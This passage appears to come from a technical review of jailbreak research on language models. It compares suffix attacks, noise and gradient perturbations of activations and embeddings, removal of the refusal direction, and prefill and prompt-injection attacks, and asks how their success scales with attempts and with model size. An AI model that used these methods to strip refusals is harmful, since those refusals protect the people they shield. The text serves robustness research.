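The gradient mattered less than the objective. On Llama-3, Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided candidates with random swaps and used the REINFORCE objective only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Random swaps did worse than guided ones under the same selection rule, so gradients still helped, but text attacks depend on them far less than embedding attacks do.

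### Models reached only through text

If an attacker can reach a model only through a text interface, the attack must still work after it is converted to text. Without the model's weights, the attacker has to compute gradients on a different model, so the attack must also transfer from that model to the target.

In principle, a short text can carry enough information for an attack. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 provide about 300 bits, and the earlier example based on Fort's count needed about 160 to force the opening "Sure". This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the main obstacle is finding the right text rather than how much information text can carry.

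Some suffixes do work on other models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) optimised suffixes on Llama-2 and Vicuna, then tried them on other models. The suffixes succeeded on 21% and 20% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but had limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

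The rates also lack a baseline. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on 47% of requests to Mistral, not far below the 60% for suffixes optimised on Mistral itself. Mistral may answer many of these requests whatever the suffix, but Biswas and colleagues don't report how often it answers them without one.

The attack that works best on the original model doesn't necessarily transfer best to other models. Regularised relaxation beat exponentiated gradient descent in direct attacks on all five models. But when suffixes were transferred between open models, exponentiated gradient descent did better in seven of eight pairings. From Llama-2 to MPT, for example, it succeeded on 26.5% of requests, compared with 14.5% for regularised relaxation.

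A provider can also screen users' prompts for optimised suffixes, which often look like gibberish. Jacob Chacko and colleagues note that filters for improbable text can detect them. But a model that resists transferred suffixes may still be vulnerable to other text attacks. Li and colleagues point to methods that need no gradients, in which the attacker repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the model's replies.

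## Experiments with hidden layers and random noise

Someone who runs a model can also alter its vectors in any layer after the input. Several groups have found that adding random noise to these vectors or to the input embeddings is often enough to make a model answer a harmful request. Using a gradient instead of noise can double the success rate when the attacker gets one try, but may hardly matter when the attacker gets dozens.

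### Adding a vector inside the model

Gu and colleagues add a vector, either random noise or one computed from a gradient, at one layer for every token the model generates. They rescale it to the activation's own mean and spread with this formula:

δ′ = mean(h) + spread(h) · (δ − mean(δ)) / spread(δ)

Here h is the activation, δ is the vector before rescaling, and the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the activation is (4, 0, 2, 2), with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.41, and the noise is (1, −1, 1, −1). Rescaling turns the noise into (3.41, 0.59, 3.41, 0.59), and the new activation is (7.41, 0.59, 5.41, 2.59). The change is large, but the rescaled noise values are of a size the layer normally handles.

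Some models need this rescaling more than others. Without it, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies rose from about 890 to more than 620,000, meaning the text had become gibberish. With it, perplexity was about 700. Rescaling made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect builds up as the model writes. Each altered activation shifts the probabilities for the next token, and the model then continues from that token while the attacker adds another vector. Gu and colleagues compared attacked runs with ordinary ones and found that the token probabilities diverged steadily over the reply. Attacks also succeeded more often when replies were longer.

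Neither result isolates the effect of the repeated noise. Two runs that begin differently would drift apart anyway, and a longer reply contains more text that the judge could flag as harmful.

### What the gradient adds

Gu and colleagues tested random noise on 12 open-weight models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. They attacked each layer of every model separately, which gave 43,200 replies for a judge model to score. On four models they also tried a single-step gradient attack, like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used on images, which aimed to produce an agreeable opening to a harmful answer.

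The results differ greatly between their two measures, success at some layer and success at the single best layer:

| Model | Some layer, noise | Some layer, gradient | Best layer, noise | Best layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 99% | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 100% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 96% | 100% | 55% | 73% |

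On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gradient seems to add 3 percentage points by the first measure and 41 by the second. The model has 32 layers, so the first measure gives an attack 32 tries at each request. If noise worked on 10% of requests at each layer, and layers were independent, it would work on 97% of requests at one or more layers. An attack that worked on 30% at each layer would reach nearly 100%, an advantage of only about 3 percentage points. Real layers aren't independent, because the same requests tend to succeed at many of them, but the first measure still misses much of the difference because it can't exceed 100%.

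The second measure also has problems. Gu and colleagues chose the best layer using results on the same 100 requests, which favours whichever layer happened to do well. Repeating the noise attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of random numbers gave success rates of 42%, 56% and 65% at the best layer. The gradient attack beats the highest of these by only 17 points. An attacker also can't assume that the best layer stays the same. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, describes the best layer as unstable and says it moves when a developer trains the model to resist.

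Having 32 tries also gives the judge more chances to err. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test replies. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, it would flag at least one of 32 harmless replies about 81% of the time. Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's errors were false flags, so the 96% for noise could be considerably too high.

There is better evidence that the gradient's direction matters. When Gu and colleagues aimed the gradient at a refusal instead of an agreeable opening, success at the best layer fell from 82% to 49% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 74% to 28% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 28% is well below the success rate of random noise on the same model.

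The formula printed in the paper adds the gradient of the loss, which should make the target text less probable. If the researchers had run it that way, aiming at a refusal in this test should have produced more harmful answers. It produced fewer, so they probably subtracted the gradient, as a targeted attack should.

They also combined noise with GCG. A short GCG run succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and adding noise raised this to 93%. But noise alone had reached 96% by the same measure, so these results give no sign that GCG helped.

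### Random directions under stricter counting

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found much lower success rates for random vectors. They added a random direction at a middle layer to both the request and the reply, and recorded how often the model complied. They tested 1,000 directions on each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. Without an added vector, neither model complied with any of the requests.

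For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues had reported rates of 41% to 65% at the best of 32 layers. Korznikov and colleagues used shorter, and so weaker, vectors and averaged over all directions at one layer. The requests and the judges also differed. Vector strength probably explains part of the gap, since stronger vectors raised Llama's rate to 18% on one test request. On Falcon3-7B, however, very strong vectors produced nonsense, which the judge counted as safe.

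Compliance averaged 4.6% but varied widely between requests. Llama complied in 13% of cases when the request concerned fraud, but in only 0.1% when it concerned economic harm. Over fifty independent tries, an attack with a 13% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once, while one with a 0.1% rate would have only about a 5% chance.

Random vectors also serve as a control for claims about meaningful ones. Sparse autoencoders split activations into directions that often match a recognisable concept, such as "brand identity". Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 of these directions on Llama, and 817 broke at least one refusal, though the average success rate was again 4.6%. In a direct comparison on one request, the meaningful directions did 1 to 4 points better than random ones. If steering towards a concept produces a harmful reply, that is therefore only weak evidence that the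 concept is related to safety.

An attacker can partly replace the gradient by selecting random directions that work. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random directions that had each broken the same request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. On Falcon3-7B this raised the success rate from 5.7% to 63.4%. The method didn't work on every model, and on Qwen2.5-32B it did worse than random directions.

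Averaging the successful directions could help the attacker if they have a component in common. Suppose 20 directions each have length 1 and a component of 0.05 along the same helpful direction. Their average keeps that 0.05, but the unrelated parts largely cancel, shrinking to a length of about 1/√20, or 0.22. Rescaling the average to length 1 raises its component along the helpful direction to about 0.22, more than four times the original.

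### Noise at the input

Noise can work without touching the later layers at all. Dubey and colleagues add it to the request's embeddings once, before the reply begins. If the reply is harmless or nonsensical, they draw new noise and try again. With enough tries, this produced a harmful reply to all 100 JailbreakBench requests on each of six open-weight models. They compared it with five other methods, including the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues:

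| Model | No attack | Embedding attack | Noise, 20 tries | Noise, more tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The column without an attack shows that the noise has an effect beyond that of random token sampling. Dubey and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 20 times, so sampling can raise the success rate in both columns. On Llama-3.1-8B, 20 tries per request succeeded on 8 of the 100 requests without noise and on all 100 with it.

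The results for SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B show little about how well any attack works, because these models answered nearly every request without one. The embedding attack lowered Mistral's rate to 70%, so the optimised vectors must have spoiled many of the answers. The other four rival methods also lowered it. Schwinn and colleagues had reported success rates close to 100% on a Mistral model of the same size, so the repeat may not have used their attack at its best. Dubey and colleagues chose the noise level for each model by trying several on a small sample of harmful requests, but they report no similar tuning for the embedding attack.

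The number of tries explains only part of the gap between random noise and the embedding attack. On five of the six models, 20 tries were enough for noise to beat it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise needed as many as 160, and the embedding attack did slightly better when both had 20.

But comparing 20 tries with noise to 20 tries with fixed vectors favours noise, because each new draw of noise is a different attack. Dubey and colleagues ran each fixed-vector attack 20 times without changing it and usually got the same kind of reply every time. As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, a success rate over many tries describes an attacker's chances only if the tries differ. A fairer test would check the fixed-vector attacks' replies at 20 stages of the optimisation, as Schwinn and colleagues did, or restart the optimisation 20 times.

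Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 points. When both could produce at most five replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50. (The change also cut it from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not be the only reason.)

The judging in the noise study is more careful than in most, because the researchers read every reply that Claude Opus 4.6 labelled unsafe. Their definition of unsafe is broad, though, and includes partial answers and harmful text repeated in a loop. They list eight cases in which only noise broke a request, but seven of these concern medical or investment advice, where it is hard to tell a harmful answer from a careless one. They also write that every method except noise failed on all six models for two requests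 that were more serious. However, their table shows that the embedding attack broke all 100 requests on SmolLM3-3B, which contradicts this claim.

### How success grows with more tries

Requests differ in their probability p of producing a harmful reply on each try, so the expected success rate after N independent tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all requests. The easy requests produce one early, and further progress depends on how many very hard requests remain. If p is 10% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half, then 100 tries will produce a harmful reply for almost all of the first half and about 1% of the second, an overall rate of just over 50%. Using the average probability, about 5%, for every request would give a prediction of more than 99%.

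Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe the share of requests still unbroken after k tries as

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

where C, ν and μ are constants. Without an attack, or with a weak one, μ is zero. Some requests are then almost perfectly safe, and the unbroken share falls slowly. With ν at 0.5, going from 100 tries to 10,000 reduces it only tenfold. A strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful reply, which makes μ positive. If that minimum is 2%, then 100 tries leave at most 13% of requests unbroken, and 500 leave fewer than one in 20,000. In their experiments, attacks with optimised text had this stronger effect on Llama-3.2-3B, but not on a more capable OpenAI model.

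Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both patterns, using noise on the input embeddings of five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The study describes the chance of a harmful reply to one request under one draw of noise as

p = e^(−α − η/T), up to a maximum of 1

Here α is a barrier that depends on the request, η is an extra barrier that changes with each draw of noise, and T is the temperature, which sets how randomly the software picks tokens. With α = 2 and T = 1, the chance is 13.5% for the luckiest noise (η = 0) and 0.7% for an unlucky draw with η = 3.

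The formula also shows when it helps to generate several replies with the same noise. In the fitted model for Llama-3.1-8B, α is typically small and η varies widely, so a given draw of noise tends to work either often or hardly ever. Repeating it brings diminishing returns after about two replies. For Gemma-2-9B, which has a higher α, returns diminish after about 15. This is consistent with the results of Dubey and colleagues, who gained little by repeating a fixed attack.

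Biroli found that ν varies with the number of tries. On the two Qwen chat models tested most closely, it rose from about 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. Using results for up to 100 draws of noise, the statistical model predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 draws to within a factor of about 1.2. The approach of *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which assumes a different spread of probabilities across requests, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

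The faster, exponential fall may come from the size of the test set. Any finite set of requests contains a hardest one, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve shows only the chance that it still fails on that one. Biroli saw the exponential pattern begin later when the set was larger, as this explanation predicts. Biroli tested only random changes, so this result doesn't rule out that the optimised text attacks of Halder and colleagues really have a minimum chance of success on every request.

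The choice of judge affects these results even more than the choice of formula. One judge model flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. When people checked a sample from Qwen2.5-3B, they found only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge harmful, compared with 79% for the second. By the first judge's labels, roughly 100 draws of noise were enough to get an unsafe reply from that model to every one of the 400 requests. By the second judge's labels, Biroli's fit gives about 20,000 draws. Under these stricter labels, up to 43 requests never got an unsafe reply, so a 100% success rate for noise is far from universal.

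### Directions that control refusal

Refusal seems to depend on a very small part of an activation. In a 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues computed a direction from the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

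Removing a direction r of length 1 from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

new h = h − (h · r) r

For example, if h is (5, 0) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then h · r is 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r. The part of h at right angles to r stays the same, so the model can keep most of its knowledge and fluency.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction worked almost as well as two, three or five. They calculated the direction in three ways, all of which worked on Qwen and two of which worked on Llama. This suggests that several directions can each control refusals, although all three calculations used the same 200 pairs of examples, so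 their results may overlap.

The finding applies only to refusals that come from safety training. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, removing even five directions didn't reliably stop the refusals. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies became incoherent.

If one direction controls refusal, an optimised change can be small because the attacker can put all of it along that direction. Each activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a random vector of that size typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Noise would therefore need to be about 64 times as long to have the same effect on refusal. This could explain why a gradient does well with a single try, while noise needs large vectors, many tries or both.

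Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random vectors disrupt the processing that produces a refusal, before there is a finished signal to cancel. Noise therefore probably doesn't work mainly by cancelling the refusal direction. When they compared the meaningful directions that had broken refusals with a known refusal direction, they found almost no overlap. Their random vectors also worked best in the early and middle layers and much worse in the late ones. Biroli's measurements also suggest this explanation. A simple linear readout could predict, before the model had written anything, which draws of noise would succeed, but it worked best when taken 80% to 95% of the way through the layers and failed completely at the embeddings.

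An attack also needs to disrupt the model only briefly. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors meant for harmless purposes, such as making a model more compliant or producing a certain format, lower the probability that a reply begins with a refusal. They also make the model's activations for harmful requests more similar to those for harmless ones. Ordinary text attacks then succeed more often, because the steered model is already closer to answering.

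Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that suppressing just one neuron was enough to bypass refusals across a range of harmful requests in each of seven models.

Other models fit the pattern less well. In *PRISM* (2026), removing the refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests by 30.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 3.4 in Qwen3-32B. Refusal may be spread over more directions in the Qwen model, or the method may have picked the wrong direction.

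## Comparisons of small and large models

Researchers have run many attacks on smaller and larger models from the same family. Some attacks succeed less often on larger models, some succeed more often, and many show no trend. Nearly all of these tests used text attacks or fixed steering vectors, so they provide little evidence about whether embedding attacks get easier as models grow.

### What "scaling" can mean

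Claims about how attacks scale with model size can refer to four different quantities:

- how many tokens an attacker can dictate, which Fort measured with κ and which tends to grow with width
- how often an attack succeeds with a fixed budget, such as ten steps or 500 queries
- how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate
- how much one fixed vector changes a model's behaviour, with no optimisation for each request

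How much harder a larger model seems to attack can depend on the measure. *ChronoPatch* (2026) describes an attack that alters a picture so that a model writes a far longer reply than it should, which wastes its owner's computing time. On the Qwen3-VL models, the share of attacks that worked within 500 queries fell from 92% at 2 billion parameters to 36% at 32 billion. The average number of queries needed rose only 3.5-fold, from 312 to 1,093, so an attacker who could make a few thousand queries would probably find a much smaller difference in success rate. Each query to the larger model also takes roughly 16 times as many operations, so the attack needs about 56 times as much computation.

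A rise in κ doesn't imply a rise in any of the others, because overcoming a refusal may take very few bits.

### Text attacks on classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues made the most systematic comparison by size. They attacked ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia suits this comparison because its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens.

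All three methods add real tokens to a text rather than changing its embeddings. They are GCG, BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token while keeping the most promising candidates, and a method that tries random tokens until an attack succeeds. The study therefore doesn't test Fort's prediction about width, which applies only to attackers who control the vectors directly.

In most of their tests, Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers instead of asking for harmful answers. They replaced the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task, such as recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, or checking whether two passwords match. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer. This measure needs no judge model, and it allows comparisons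 with models far too small to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

Without training against attacks, larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models seemed more robust on film reviews and on picking the less harmful of two conversations, but not on spam.

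Howe and colleagues also ran one test with harmful requests on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and GCG succeeded less often with every increase in size. They counted only the requests that a model had refused before the attack, about 56% for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. That rule can't easily explain the trend, because excluding the requests on which the small model was weakest should make it look stronger. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example of safety training. This is plausible, but Alibaba trained these chat models, so the researchers couldn't check that every size had received the same safety training.

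### How much computation an attack needs

Longer attacks succeeded more often at every size. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a · log C + b

Here p is the success rate, C is the computation used in the attack, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. If a is 1, ten times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%. If a is 0.5, the same increase raises a 1% rate to only about 3%.

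The study's preprint, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), gives the fitted slope, *a*, of attack success against the attacker's computation for each task. With GCG, the slope generally fell as Pythia models grew on four of the six tasks, so extra computation helped the attacker less against larger models. Model size had little effect on the slope in the other two tasks, comparing passwords and comparing word lengths. BEAST showed the opposite trend on spam, with extra computation helping the attacker more against larger models in both families.

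The comparison between model sizes depends on how computation is counted. Howe and colleagues measure an attack's computation as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. Running a model on one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and computing gradients takes about 4N more. Pretraining therefore takes about 6N operations per token. Since all Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, one attack step uses the same share of pretraining compute at every size. In absolute terms, a step against the largest model takes about 1,500 times as many operations as a step against the smallest. Larger models in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families therefore always took more operations to attack. Larger Pythia models also needed more steps, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps.

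### Training against the attack

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist the attacks. In each round they attacked some of the training examples, added 200 of the attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

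Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation overall because each round took more. All sizes improved at similar rates, so the larger models' initial lead in robustness stayed about the same.

Size did help when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks that added a suffix to the end of the text. When they instead inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the start, no size was reliably protected. An attack on the embeddings differs from the training examples much more than a moved suffix does, so this protection may not carry over to it at any size.

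To compare the two sides, they calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input (A) after a developer has spent a given amount on adversarial training (D). On logarithmic scales the results lie roughly on a line, which corresponds to

A = c · D^s

If s is 1, a developer who doubles D forces the attacker to double A. Howe and colleagues found s below 1 at every model size they studied. The attacker has the advantage at all of these sizes, in the sense that if both sides double their computation, the attack succeeds more often than before. If s were 0.5, for instance, doubling D would raise A by only 41%.

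However, the constant c grew with model size. When defence used the same share of pretraining compute, an attacker needed a larger share against a larger model. If this trend continued, very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but Howe and colleagues offer this only as an extrapolation.

A slope below 1 also doesn't mean that attacking takes less computation than defending. The developer does the training once, while the attacker in these tests has to repeat the attack for every input. The slope could be quite different for embedding attacks, which take a small fraction of GCG's time. Howe and colleagues point out that developers could also use such attacks to generate training examples with less computation, which might shift the balance towards defence.

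### Text attacks on chat models

Outside this study, text attacks on chat models show no consistent effect of size. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 models gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of test prompts at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often gave a warning and then answered in full, while the smallest refused.

Results for prompt injection are equally mixed. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a document to make a model that reads it do something its user didn't ask for. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the success rate on Qwen2.5 models rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The larger model ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which may have affected the result. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank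 search results. Success mostly rose with size in Gemma-3, but one injection worked 75% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model and 3% on the next size up.

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested attacks that put false instructions in notices to pilots. The attacks succeeded between 53% and 64% of the time on seven open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and the rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Each rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the models come from several developers, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect of size.

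Attacks that aim only to make a model answer wrongly also show no consistent trend with model size. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reworded exam questions and found that smaller models often did as well as or better than larger ones from the same family. In several runs, the largest Llama 3.2 model tested lost more accuracy than the smaller ones.

### Different families and different training

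Comparisons between models from different developers can show attack success rising or falling with size, depending on which models are chosen. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports success rates of 30.8% for Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, 62.0% for Mistral with 7 billion, and 18.4% and 17.2% for two Llama models with 8 billion. The larger model is easier to attack if Mistral is compared with the 3-billion Llama, but harder if Mistral is compared with either 8-billion Llama. The most obvious difference between the models is how their developers trained them to refuse, which parameter counts don't capture.

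Training can greatly affect how well a model resists attacks, even among models of the same size. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models with text attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The smallest, with 12 billion parameters, and the largest, Kimi K2 with a trillion, both gave harmful answers to at least 97% of requests. Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the same size that reasons before it answers, was the most resistant of the ten.

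Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences other than size, but developers may still train each size differently, and they seldom publish the details. Howe and colleagues estimate that Alibaba pretrained the smallest Qwen2.5 model on about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

Smaller models can also look safer because they are less capable. Hossain and colleagues tested the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B after a range of attacks, mostly fine-tuning, and found average harmfulness scores of 0.76 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. The refusal rates were similar, at 12% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

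### Success rates near 100%

When an attack nearly always works, even a large difference between models barely shows in their success rates. A tenfold increase in the odds of success raises a rate of 50% to 91%, but a rate of 99% only to 99.9%. A test with 100 requests would easily detect the first change and almost certainly miss the second.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) attacked models by writing the opening of the reply and letting the model continue. In most of the model families they compared, success rates were similar at every size and often close to 100%. In one group of Qwen3 reasoning models, the larger ones were easier to attack. These results support their conclusion that size alone doesn't make a model more robust, but they are much weaker evidence that size has no effect, because the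 attack counted as successful on a request if any of about 115 replies was harmful. By this measure, the success rate would be above 99% whether a model replied harmfully on 4% of tries or 40%.

Success rates can also fail to distinguish between models in attacks on embeddings, as Schwinn and colleagues' identical results on small and large Llama models showed. Counting tries can reveal differences that the success rate hides. Dubey and colleagues reached 100% success with random noise on all six of their models, but the average number of tries before the first harmful reply ranged from 1.4 for the largest model, GLM-4-9B, to 9.0 for the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. This doesn't establish a trend with model size, since the six models come from six families and the other four needed between 1.6 and 1.8 tries whatever their size.

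### The effect of one fixed vector

Several groups have measured how strongly a single vector affects models of different sizes. In activation steering, researchers compute the vector from pairs of examples that differ in one respect, in much the same way as the refusal direction, and add it to the activations at a chosen layer. They do not optimise the vector for a particular request, so the results measure how sensitive a model is to a given vector, not how well a gradient attack could work.

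Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the three Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice questions with one refusing and one compliant option. The largest effect on the answers shrank as models grew, and they summarise it as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion model, 0.09 for the 13-billion model and 0.08 for the 70-billion model.

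Three models are too few to establish this formula as a law, because it has three constants. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off, and the study had no fourth model to test it on. The formula also fails just outside the tested range. If y is the change in the share of refusing answers, as its values suggest, it can't exceed 1, but the formula gives more than 1 for any model with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters. The results support only a sizeable drop between the two smaller models and almost none between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

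Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model's additional processing weakens the steering vector's effect. Another possible explanation is that larger models need a stronger vector. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), Hao, Panda and colleagues, including Ali, varied the vector's strength while steering Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters towards traits such as honesty and agreeableness. Both models reached the same peak effect, but the smaller one reached it at a strength of about 2 and the larger one at about 6. In a test that used a strength of 2 for both, the larger model would have seemed harder to steer, even though the vector could change its answers just as much at a higher strength.

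The direction of the trend varies among other model families. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times across five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although the number of steerable concepts stopped growing at 2.8 billion. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined score for success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 settings and the larger one in 2.

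The study closest to harmful answers found that sensitivity grows with size. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness while sending them harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of the requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when they added a simple text attack. Vectors that pointed away from the model's refusal direction tended to raise the success rate. For each model they fitted

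change in success rate per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos

where cos is the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With one of the text attacks in place, the fits were:

| Model | γ₁ | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125 | 85% |
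| Qwen2.5-14B | −181 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −193 | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | −37 | 87% |
| Gemma-7B | −82 | 87% |

Compared with a vector at right angles to refusal, one with a cosine of −0.2 would add 25 percentage points per unit of strength on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 39 on the 32-billion one. This contradicts the trend in Llama 2. But family again mattered more than size, since γ₁ grew only about 1.5 times from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while it differed more than threefold between the three 7-billion-parameter models.

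Some of the growth within Qwen may have causes other than greater sensitivity. The larger Qwen models complied less often before steering, which left more room for their success rates to rise. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also used the same range of multipliers for every model without first scaling the vectors to a common length. If the vectors in larger models were longer relative to the activations, the same multiplier would have changed those activations by a larger proportion.

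### Embedding attacks within one family

No published test seems to run one embedding attack across a single model family that extends above 10 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues come closest. They ran an embedding attack on all their models, including Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 8 billion. They tried 40 configurations per model for the fine-tuning attacks, but used a single configuration throughout for the embedding attack because it took seven to eight times as much computation. A step size that works well on one model can work badly on another, as the recitation experiments on Pythia showed, so this design can't separate the effect of size from poor tuning. The lack of tuning could also help explain why the attack seemed mild on their models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

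The larger models were tested only with fine-tuning attacks. After one such attack, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning can clearly remove the larger models' safeguards, but these scores don't measure how easily an attack through the embeddings could do the same.

The differences between models also depend on the embedding attack. The method of Li, Fung and colleagues, which shifts the request's own embeddings, succeeded at nearly the same rate on four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The success rates of rival attacks on the same requests varied much more from model to model. A trend found with one attack might therefore not appear with another.

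### An experiment that would settle the question

To test the effect of model size convincingly, researchers would start with base models from one family and give them all the same safety training. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the smallest may have to be left out because it was pretrained differently. The researchers would tune the attack separately for each model and use only requests that every model refuses without an attack.

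Comparisons of small and large models also need to allow for differences in ability. One way is to fine-tune a copy of each model to answer everything, then divide the attacked model's harmfulness score by the copy's. Suppose an attacked small model scores 0.4 and its unrestricted copy 0.5, while an attacked large model scores 0.6 and its copy 0.9. The large model looks more vulnerable on raw scores, but the attack recovered 80% of what the small model could do and only 67% of what the large one could.

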